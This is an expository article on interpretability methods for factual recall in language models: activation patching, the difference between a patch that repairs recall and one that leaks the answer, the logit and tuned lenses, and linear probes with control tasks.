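# Measuring whether a patched hidden state carries the answer

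## What does it mean for a patched state to carry the answer?

Activation patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. A researcher records an internal state of a language model while the model processes one prompt, copies that state into the same model while it processes another prompt, and checks what the model then predicts. Researchers have often applied the technique to simple facts, such as where a landmark stands, who owns a company, or which city is a country's capital.

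Patching can be used to explain factual errors. Suppose a model names the wrong capital, and copying in a hidden state makes it name the right one. The patch may have corrected whatever went wrong, or the copied state may have already held the right answer and simply supplied it. To tell these apart, we need to know what a hidden state is and how a model gets from a question to a fact.

### Hidden states and the next word

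A large language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). To write more than one token, the model appends the token it has selected to the text and runs again.

Most language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). The vector that the model holds at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it. An attention block lets the position collect information from other positions, though only from earlier ones and from itself, never from later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each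 position separately. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some normalization steps, we have

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ that of the MLP.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but it predicts the word that continues the prompt from the state at the last position only, such as the state at "is" in "The capital of France is".

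The subject-token state is the hidden state at the last token of the subject, here "France", and the final-token state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Because attention is one-way, the subject-token state can only reflect the subject and the words before it. It can therefore reflect the request for a capital in "The capital of France is", but not in "France's capital is", where "capital" comes after the subject.

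### How a transformer recalls a fact

A fact of this kind has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an answer (Paris). The usual account of how a model gets from the subject and relation to the answer comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 queries that the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe three steps.

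In the early layers, the subject-token state accumulates attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues projected this state onto the vocabulary, took the fifty highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share of them occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens include Marvel, Ultron and Stark. MLPs add most of these attributes. When they switched off ten consecutive early MLP blocks in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%, whereas switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

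The relation reaches the final token next, followed by the subject. To establish this order, the researchers blocked the final position from attending to chosen words over a window of several layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. Blocking the relation's words had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did.

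Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer. The final-token state, which by now contains the request, serves as a query on the attribute-rich state at the subject. In 68.2% of the queries given to GPT-2, at least one attention block wrote a vector into the final position whose top token was the word the model then predicted. MLP blocks did the same in 31.3%.

Later work has complicated the account of where the knowledge comes from. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention blocks contribute more in models based on Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject has to pass through before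 the model can answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this set usually had several layers, not always adjacent, and for about four facts in five they found a second set, deeper in the model, that also sufficed. They call the view that facts sit in particular MLP layers simplistic. Neither result contradicts the order of the steps, which we need to interpret a patch.

### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of one model. In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its internal states. In the corrupted run it reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts Rome. In the patched run it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites its state with the stored one:

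$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h_j^{\ell}(\text{donor})$$

The donor is the prompt that supplies the state, and the recipient is the prompt whose run receives it. The positions $i$ and $j$ usually play the same role in their prompts, such as the last token of the subject. After the patch, the model recomputes everything that depends on the altered state and leaves the rest unchanged. So a patch at the final token does not change the states at the recipient's subject, which keep whatever attributes the earlier layers gave them.

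For an answer $r$, such as Paris, the patching effect is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{patched}}(r) - \mathbb{P}_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$$

If Paris has a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.62 in the patched run, the effect is 0.60. Zhang and Nanda prefer a measure that sets the right answer against its rival. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome. The normalized effect is then

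$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the clean run's preference in full. With logit differences of 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, it comes to one half.

Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's vectors instead of replacing the subject. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, they found peaks two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. Noise also suits our purposes less well because a noised prompt has no right answer of its own to compete with the donor's answer.

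Studies of factual errors do not need artificial corruption because the model already fails without it. The failed run takes the place of the corrupted one.

### One correction, two explanations

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon", but completes "France is governed from the city of" with "Paris". A researcher copies the final token's hidden state after some middle layer of the second prompt into the final token of the first prompt at the same layer. The model now completes the first prompt with "Paris".

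The patch may have repaired the recipient's recall, or it may have supplied the answer directly. In the first case, the donor's state contained something that the recipient's state lacked, perhaps a well-formed request for a capital. The recipient's remaining layers applied this request to the recipient's own "France", and attention extracted Paris. In the second case, the donor had already recalled Paris by the layer at which the researcher copied the state. The remaining layers then only had to pass Paris on, and the recipient's state at "France" did not affect the answer.

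In *repair*, the recipient's remaining layers compute the right answer from the recipient's own subject, whereas in *answer leakage* the patched state already specifies the answer. Both produce the same word, so the output can't distinguish them. A more sensitive measure doesn't help either, because the patching effect and the normalized logit difference both measure how far the model moved toward "Paris", and either process can move it by any amount.

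He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, found the same ambiguity in a much simpler setting, small language models that they built from separate modules. One module tracks who holds each object and another tracks where each person is. To say where the football is, the network needs both. The first module may send the holder's name, which the second looks up in its own memory; He and Wu call this recombination. Or the message may already contain the location, which the second module just forwards; they call this relay. He and Wu trained two models that differ only in their training data, and found that one relays while the other recombines. Both models answer correctly, both fail when the researchers cut the channel between the modules, and an ordinary patch gives the same result for both.

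That example shows that the ambiguity is real, at least for networks of this kind. Relay corresponds to leakage, and recombination corresponds to repair. The correspondence is imperfect because He and Wu's main model has only one route for information to pass between modules, while a large pretrained transformer has many. If anything, this makes the transformer harder to interpret. He and Wu could tell their two models apart only by taking the message from a different input, so that forwarding and recombining would produce different words.

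The choice of donor prompt also affects what a leaking patch can show. In the example, the donor prompt does not mention Paris, so the model must have recalled it, and even a leaking patch shows that the fact is somewhere in the model's weights. With a donor such as "Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is", a leaking patch would not show this, because the model could have copied "Paris" from the prompt.

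### What a state may carry

"The answer" and "something short of the answer" is too coarse a division. There are at least four things that a copied state could contribute to the right output:

1. It may carry the answer, Paris. The remaining layers need only turn it into a prediction. This is leakage.
2. It may carry the identity of the subject, France. Something downstream still has to get from France to its capital. If the recipient's prompt is about France too, and its own state at that position was a poor one, this counts as repair.
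3. It may carry the request, to name a capital. The recipient must supply the country and find the answer. This is repair.
4. It may carry a general condition that lets recall run, and that has nothing to do with France or with capitals. This too is repair, and perhaps the purest kind.

There are examples of the last two. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied final-token states from prompts asking for the language of Japan into prompts asking for the capital of France. In the middle layers, the usual result was French, rather than Paris or Japanese, so the donor's request was applied to the recipient's country. As for a general condition, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, restored recall of a fact using final-token states from questions about other facts. They also restored it using a single direction that contained nothing about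 the fact.

The subject's identity needs more care than the others, because a donor about a different subject changes the question. If we replace the vector for "France" with the vector for "Japan" before the first layer, the effect is the same as typing "Japan" into the prompt, and a competent model will answer "Tokyo". This is the donor's answer, but we shouldn't call it leakage, because the patched vector did not contain a finished answer. It isn't repair either, because the model correctly answered a different question without computing anything from the recipient's own subject.

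A case from Lincroft and colleagues shows how hard it can be to classify a single patch by inspection. They copied the state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt that ends "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from Rome to Paris. When they projected the copied state onto the vocabulary (the logit lens), France ranked first and Paris third. So the state carried the answer to some extent, but it presumably also carried the tower's identity, from which later layers could have computed the city. Lincroft and colleagues describe the state in such a result as causally sufficient for the new output in that context. This is correct, but it doesn't establish what the later layers did with the state.

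### Leakage by degrees

The architecture suggests that a state can carry the answer partially. Before the first layer, the final-token state is just the vector for the word "is" plus any position information, so copying it from a prompt with the same last word brings no information about France or Paris. After the last layer, only the projection onto the vocabulary remains, so a patch there reproduces the donor's prediction exactly, whatever the recipient's prompt was about, and leakage is complete by construction. The answer arrives somewhere between these two points, and there is no reason to expect it to arrive all at once. Agarwal found that in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the final-token state carries the request in the middle layers and the specific answer only in the late layers. The late states still carry the request, but when the two conflict, the prediction follows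 the answer.

The subject-token state can also carry the answer partially, since it may contain the answer among many other attributes. Whenever attention extracted an answer, Geva and colleagues checked how highly the subject-token state itself had ranked it. The average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which is far better than chance but far too low for the state to produce the answer on its own. In a sense, a state for France contains Paris, along with the Eiffel Tower, wine and Napoleon. But the model still has to select Paris, and that selection is a substantial part of recall. I would count a patch of this kind as leaking a little, because it does some of the recipient's work.

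It is hard to tell from the size of a patch's effect how much of the work the patch did. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) attempts this by copying activations from prompts with ten worked examples of an abstract pattern into prompts with only one. On the pattern ABA, where the third item repeats the first, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. The researchers argue that a patch that only injected the answer token should have raised accuracy to 99%, the model's own level with ten examples, and that the shortfall implies the patch worked through an earlier computation of the rule. This argument is weak on its own, because accuracy would also fall short of 99% if the patch injected the answer at partial strength and the answer had to compete with whatever the model was about to predict.

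### What a leaking patch leaves undecided

The distinction matters more because missing knowledge no longer seems to be the main cause of the strongest models' mistakes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that these models encode more than 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and that the bottleneck is recall. An explanation of a factual error therefore has to identify what went wrong in recall, and a patch that removes the error looks like the right evidence.

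Suppose, though, that the patch that turned Lyon into Paris was a leaking one, applied at the final token after layer 25 of 32. Its success shows that the recipient's own state at that point lacked the answer, or held it too weakly to determine the output, and that the seven layers above could still produce Paris once they had it. It doesn't show what failed in the earlier layers. The MLPs may never have added Paris to the state at "France", the request for the capital may not have reached the final token, or attention may have extracted the wrong attribute, a large French city instead of the capital. Injecting Paris would correct the output in all three cases, so the patch's success is not evidence for any one of them.

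Both causes occur in practice. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three models by whether the right answer ever ranked among the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the subject. They attributed an error to failed extraction of the answer if it did, and to failed enrichment of the subject if it didn't. Failed extraction accounted for 77.9% of the errors in Llama-2 and 69.8% in Pythia, but only 32.7% in GPT-J. The exact shares depend on the choice of a 1% threshold. Still, a researcher who guessed at the cause from a leaking patch could not have noticed that GPT-J differs from the other two.

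A patch that corrects an error is more informative because it helps locate the fault. If the patched state carries only the request, then the recipient's subject must already have had usable attributes, and the upper layers must have been able to extract the right one. The fault was in how the request had formed at the final token by the patched layer. If a better state for "France" corrects the error, the fault was in the subject's state, at or below the patched layer.

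Even then, the patch identifies a place in the run, not which weights are at fault. In *Weight Patching*, a study of how models follow instructions, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a component can look decisive under activation patching because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, even though the capability is in those earlier components' weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that a successful patch does not prove that the patched state is the only cause, and that a failed one does not prove it irrelevant. The spare routes that Hochman and colleagues found lend some support to both warnings in the case of facts. A model that can reach Paris through two sets of layers may recover through one of them even though the fault was in the other.

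## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens measure the answer in a state?

A successful patch does not show what the copied state contained, so a researcher may try to decode the state before copying it. A lens turns a hidden state into a ranking of possible next words. The researcher applies the lens to the donor's state at the layer and position of the patch, and compares the result with the ranking from the recipient's state at the same place, which the patch will overwrite.

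### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the steps by which a transformer turns its last hidden state into a prediction, and applies them to a state from an earlier layer:

1. Pass the state through the model's final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size and weights its coordinates.
2. Multiply the result by the matrix that produces the logits, called the unembedding matrix $W_U$.
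3. Apply softmax.

$$z^{\ell} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell}), \qquad p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(z^{\ell})$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the logit lens to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. In 2020, nostalgebraist used it to decode GPT-2's hidden states and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily toward the model's final answer.

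Not everyone normalizes the state first. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives a formula without this step, and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a study of a multilingual model, deliberately uses the state before normalization. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, normalize any vector that has not already passed through a normalization layer. The size of the vector sets the scale of the logits, and scaling the logits up concentrates the softmax probability on the top tokens. Lens probabilities from studies that handle normalization differently may therefore not be comparable.

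Belrose and colleagues explain what the lens computes. The final state is the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add. If $u^k$ is the addition made by layer $k$, the model's actual logits are

$$z^{L} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u^{k}\Big)$$

The logit lens gives the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the state. Answer leakage means roughly that this prediction is already the answer. If the lens ranks Paris first in the donor's final-token state, no further recall is needed in the recipient.

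A high reading at a middle layer is evidence about what the state contains at that point, but it doesn't predict the output, because later layers may still change the answer. Datta and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models' accuracy was close to the chance rate of 33%, although their early and middle layers encoded the right count. The researchers traced the errors to the MLPs in the last two layers, and sometimes to attention in the last layer, which lowered the right answer's probability.

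### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. Belrose and colleagues found no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token. The lens was also biased toward some tokens and against others, regardless of the text. This bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

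These models are old, but the weakness persists. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the lens's failure at middle layers as well documented. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* says the main limitation is the assumption that intermediate states share a vector space with the output vocabulary.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so setting their sum to zero produces a vector unlike any that the unembedding matrix normally receives. And the model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned affine map, which they call a translator, for each layer:

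$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h + b_{\ell})$$

The vector $b_{\ell}$ stands in for the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix $A_{\ell}$ converts the layer's representation into the one used at the end. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only the translator, so as to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{L}\,\|\,p^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}}\big)\big]$$

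where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the lens's distribution is from the model's final one. The target is the model's own output and not the truth. If a model reliably completes a prompt with the wrong city, a well-trained tuned lens will predict the wrong city too.

Belrose and colleagues started each translator at the identity, so the tuned lens began as a logit lens. They then trained the translators on ordinary text for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The trained lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the text better, in models of up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna. Researchers studying factual errors can therefore often use a base model's lens on its chat version.

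### Scoring a reading

The simplest way to score how strongly a reading favors the answer $r$ is by the rank of $r$ among all tokens. Researchers often apply a cutoff. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), for example, counts a prompt as decoded if the right token is among the top ten. Ranks are easy to compare across layers, but they don't show how far apart the tokens' scores are, so a rise from second place to first may reflect a small change in score or a large one.

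The log-probability $\log p^{\ell}(r)$ keeps the distances, but it depends on every other token in the vocabulary. It can rise because an unrelated word fell. The margin avoids this. It is the logit difference that Zhang and Nanda use to score patches, here read from the lens, and its rival $w$ should in a study of errors be the wrong answer that the model gave:

$$M^{\ell}(r,w) = z^{\ell}_r - z^{\ell}_w = \log p^{\ell}(r) - \log p^{\ell}(w)$$

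The two expressions are equal because the softmax denominator cancels. Datta and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. They prefer logits to probabilities for scoring patches because a token's probability drops sharply once the token leaves the top few, and small changes in its logit then distort the score. They use the difference between the two probabilities to measure how far a wrong answer has overtaken the right one.

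None of these scores means much without a baseline. One baseline is the state that the patch replaces, which gives the gain

$$G(r) = \log p^{\ell}(r \mid h_{\text{donor}}) - \log p^{\ell}(r \mid h_{\text{recipient}})$$

Another baseline is the average log-probability of $r$ in states from prompts that use the donor's wording but have different subjects. Subtracting this average removes what the wording alone contributes.

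Suppose a model wrongly names Rome as the capital of France, but completes a differently worded prompt about France with Paris. A researcher decodes the final-token states from both prompts, and a state from the second prompt with Spain in place of France. We consider only three cities to keep the arithmetic short.

| State | Logit of Paris | Logit of Rome | Logit of Tokyo | Probability of Paris | Log-probability of Paris |
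|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, about France | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| Recipient, unpatched | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.11 | −2.24 |
| Donor's wording, about Spain | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.42 | −0.86 |

For the donor, the probability of Paris is $e^6/(e^6+e^4+e^3) = 403.4/478.1 = 0.84$. For the recipient, it is $e^3/(e^3+e^5+e^3) = 20.1/188.6 = 0.11$. The gain in log probability is $-0.17-(-2.24) = 2.07$ nats (the unit of natural logarithms), an almost eightfold increase in probability. Paris moves from joint second to first, and its margin over Rome goes from −2 to 2.

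The gain over the Spain state, however, is only 0.69 nats, a factor of two. The other 1.38 nats also appear with a donor unrelated to France, perhaps because the second wording makes Rome less likely whatever the country. Reporting only the 2.07 would overstate how much the donor's state specifies about France in particular. The figure would also change if we added more words to the vocabulary, but the margin would not.

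### Extraction rates

A lens can also decode what a single block adds to the state. Geva and colleagues did this for each attention block's contribution $a_N^{\ell}$ to the final position $N$. They call it an extraction event when the contribution's top token is the token that the model finally predicts:

$$\arg\max\,(W_U\,a_N^{\ell}) = \arg\max\,p_N^{L}$$

For both attention and MLP blocks, a layer's extraction rate is the share of queries with an event at that layer. The overall rates in GPT-2, 68.2% for attention and 31.3% for MLPs, are the shares of queries with an event in at least one of the model's 48 layers. On average, a query had events in 2.15 attention blocks and 0.38 MLP blocks.

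When Geva and colleagues let the final position attend only to the first token of the prompt, the attention rate fell to zero, which suggests that the original rate was not a coincidence, even with 48 chances per query. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the rate only to 30.2%, possibly because words after the subject had already absorbed some of its content.

Attention does not dominate extraction in every model and language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024) measured extraction in three multilingual models. In XGLM and EuroLLM, which like GPT-2 predict text from left to right, MLPs extracted the answer much more often than in GPT-2. In most languages, they often extracted an answer that no earlier attention block had extracted, so they were not just passing on what attention had found. Attention still dominated in English. Extraction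 rates varied between languages, and the researchers suggest that counting only top-ranked matches may explain some of the variation. The layers where extraction peaked in English match those where transplanted states begin to carry the answer.

Some evidence suggests that the extraction rate tracks how well recall works. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared LLaMA-7B with ten versions trained to follow instructions. Among the ten, those with higher attention extraction rates in layers 13 to 21 also gave more consistent answers when the researchers rephrased a question, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.92. Yet the original LLaMA had one of the highest extraction rates and was less consistent than most of the ten. The researchers attribute this to the original model's state for the subject, which contained fewer of the subject's attributes.

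An extraction event suggests the layer at which the answer enters the final-token state, so a patched state probably has the answer if it was copied from above that layer and probably lacks it if it was copied from below. But the event concerns only one contribution to the state, which the rest of the state may outweigh. It is also defined by the word the model predicts, so when the model answers a prompt wrongly, the event marks the extraction of the wrong answer.

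### Answers that the lens misses

Suppose one layer held the same information as the next but with the coordinates rotated. A later layer could undo the rotation, but multiplying the rotated state by $W_U$ would give arbitrary words. A low logit-lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks the answer.

The lens decodes only the next token. If the model is about to write "The capital of France is the city of Paris", a perfect reading at "is" would rank "the" first. The answer may also appear as a synonym or in another language, so *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages.

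Nadaf's study, which covers twelve tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, is the largest recent test of what lenses fail to detect. It uses function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its state. Nadaf computes them by subtracting the average state on prompts without worked examples from the average state on prompts with them. On the capitals task, a function vector brought Llama-3.1-8B to 88% accuracy. But in the states without the vector, the logit lens ranked the right capital in the top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. Nadaf concludes that the vectors work through parts of the state that the lens cannot decode.

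The 5.6% figure for capitals is weaker evidence of a hidden answer than it looks. It comes from the last layer, where the lens reproduces the model's own prediction. The right capital was therefore almost always missing from the model's top ten next tokens too, so the lens did not miss an answer the model was about to output. The scoring rules also differ, since Nadaf counts a steered run as correct if the capital appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but scores the lens only on the next token.

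The lenses gave a clearer false negative when the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B was asked for the first letter of a word. Neither lens put the right letter in the top ten more than 8.1% of the time at any layer. Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the letter from the state. At layer 38 of 42, it was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for an identical network trained on shuffled labels. The letter was therefore in the state, but in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode. The trained network also recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where steering worked and the logit lens failed.

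Nadaf reports that the tuned lens helped find such answers in only 1 of 14 cases, but this is little evidence about the full tuned lens, because Nadaf's version is much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues proposed. It rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, so it can't undo a rotation. It has about 8,000 parameters for each layer of Llama, where a full matrix would have about 17 million. Nadaf also trained it to reproduce the final state by squared error rather than to match the output distribution.

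### Answers that the lens finds too easily

Common words can make an uninformative state look informative. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models as they continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens of the language made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions, compared with 33% at the output. The logit lens instead ranked rare tokens first in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attributed this to failed decoding, since most of the vocabulary consists of rare tokens.

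They also checked whether training the tuned lens had caused the bias toward frequent words. They retrained a lens with the influence of "the" cut to a thousandth, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. They conclude that the early states support little more than a guess based on word frequency.

Something similar should hold for facts. A state that contains the request for a capital, but nothing about the country, would decode to a mixture of capitals in which the most discussed ones rank highest. Paris would then score well for both France and Mongolia. The comparison with other subjects is meant to detect this. The risk is greatest when few answers are possible. In Nadaf's task about the colors of objects, networks trained on shuffled labels still had the right color in their top ten at least 88% of the time.

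Matching only the first token causes another kind of false match. A lens scores one token at a time, so Geva and colleagues counted "Wash" as the answer if the model split "Washington" after those letters. By this rule, "San" is correct for both San José and San Salvador. The problem is worse for Mexico City, which begins with the country's name, because a lens that returned the input token would seem to have found the answer. The Aya-23 study reduces false matches by ignoring probabilities below 0.1, but a threshold doesn't help when the wrong and right answers share their first token. Choosing facts whose answers are single, distinct tokens is safer.

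An answer's length also affects the depth at which it appears. Gupta and colleagues found that when the models recalled a fact correctly, single-token answers reached the top ranks at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of a longer answer did so at around layer 25 in both. The delay disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact. A researcher therefore can't rely on an average over answers of different lengths, or over successful prompts only, to judge whether a state at layer 22 should already contain the answer.

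### Why a tuned lens can run ahead of the model

The tuned lens also has a problem that the logit lens lacks. It is trained to find the affine map that best predicts the final output from an earlier state, and that output includes what the layers in between compute.

Suppose the final-token state at layer 15 contains one component for France and another for the request to name a capital, and the model looks up the answer at layer 20. The translator can learn to turn the France component into higher logits for Paris, Lyon and wine, and the request component into higher logits for Paris, Rome and Tokyo. If each component adds 2 to the logits of its words, Paris gains 4 and every other word gains at most 2. The tuned lens then ranks Paris first, five layers before the model looks it up.

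Belrose and colleagues argue that the tuned lens's training target doesn't reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This is an advantage over a decoder trained on correct answers. But what the model has learned includes what its later layers do, so the argument doesn't rule out that the lens computes an answer the state doesn't yet contain. The lens's only input is the state, so if it outputs Paris for France and Rome for Italy, the two states must differ in a way that distinguishes the countries. That difference may still encode the country rather than the name of its capital.

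Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. In Pythia 410M, they removed the directions in the hidden states that most affected the lens's output and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on features the model doesn't use. But the correlation would be high whether the later layers pass on a finished answer or compute the answer from those features.

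A more direct check is whether a tuned-lens reading predicts the effect of a patch. Gupta and colleagues copied final-token states from sentiment questions, with the answers "positive" and "negative", into multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. With states from early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but with states from later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the permitted answers above all other words. In Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens indicated a layer later than the actual change, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top words. The test concerns the type of answer rather than a particular fact, so it supports the tuned lens only indirectly here.

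It makes sense to decode a donor's state with both lenses. If the logit lens ranks Paris first, the answer is already in the form the model outputs. If only the tuned lens ranks it first, the state may contain a finished answer in another form, or it may contain the country and the request, and the recipient's layers would still have to work out Paris from them.

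## When does a probe or an inspection prompt supply the answer itself?

A tuned lens that ranks Paris first may have computed Paris from the country and the request rather than read it from the hidden state. Probes and inspection prompts are more prone to this problem. A probe is trained on labeled examples, so it can learn the capital of France from the labels. An inspection prompt passes the state to a language model that can usually produce the capital itself.

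### Training a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property. To test for a fact, a researcher has it choose from a fixed list of candidate answers, such as fifty capitals. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define a linear probe by

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)_y$$

The matrix $A$ has one row for each candidate, so a candidate's score is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates plus a constant. The researcher runs the language model on many prompts, records the state at one layer and position in each, and labels each state with the right answer. Training then adjusts $A$ and $b$, but not the language model, to minimize the average of $-\log p(y \mid h)$ over the labeled states.

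Because a probe doesn't use the unembedding matrix, it can find an answer in a form that the logit lens misses, but it can also learn facts that aren't in the state. Suppose each state contained only the identity of the country, say $(1, 0)$ for France and $(0, 1)$ for Japan. A probe with the row $(5, 0)$ for Paris and $(0, 5)$ for Tokyo gives Paris a probability of $e^5/(e^5+1) = 0.99$ when it receives the state for France. If we swap the two rows, the probe gives Tokyo that probability instead. Training produces the first version only because the labels pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo.

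Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), so a linear probe trained on only fifty countries can almost always fit any assignment of capitals to countries. The probe would also score almost perfectly on new sentences about the same countries, which would make it look as though the states contained the capitals.

### Holding out subjects

One remedy is to train the probe on some subjects and test it on others. If Austria wasn't in the training data, the probe can't have memorized Austria's language, so if it answers "German", the state must have contained information that indicated German.

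Testing a probe on subjects held out of its training works for relations in which many subjects share an answer, such as languages, currencies and continents. It fails for capitals because no two countries share one, so a probe trained without France has no training examples whose answer is Paris. If its candidate answers come from the training labels, it can't output Paris.

The name of a held-out subject can also reveal the answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) invented people whose countries of origin and favorite foods matched what their names suggest. A language model given only the question, with no other information about these people, named the right country 36% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 2%. A probe could learn the same associations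 from states that contain only a name. Researchers should therefore compare it with a second probe trained on the subject's embedding, the word's vector before the first layer.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure memorization directly. In their control task, every word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No state can contain a label that the researcher drew at random. The probe can only recognize the word and recall its label from training. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

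$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on parts of speech, with states from ELMo, a language model older than most transformers. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
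| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the large network memorized random labels almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about what the states contain. Even the linear probe memorized many of the random labels.

For facts, the control would assign each country a random capital from the list. Hewitt and Liang's analysis implies that a probe can't beat chance on the control task for words it didn't see in training. If the researcher holds out subjects, control accuracy therefore falls to chance, and the control adds little. If the researcher can't hold out subjects, as with capitals, a linear probe will probably fit both the real and the random capitals perfectly. Selectivity is then near zero whether or not the states contain the capitals, so the control shows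 that the probe is uninformative but doesn't provide a better one.

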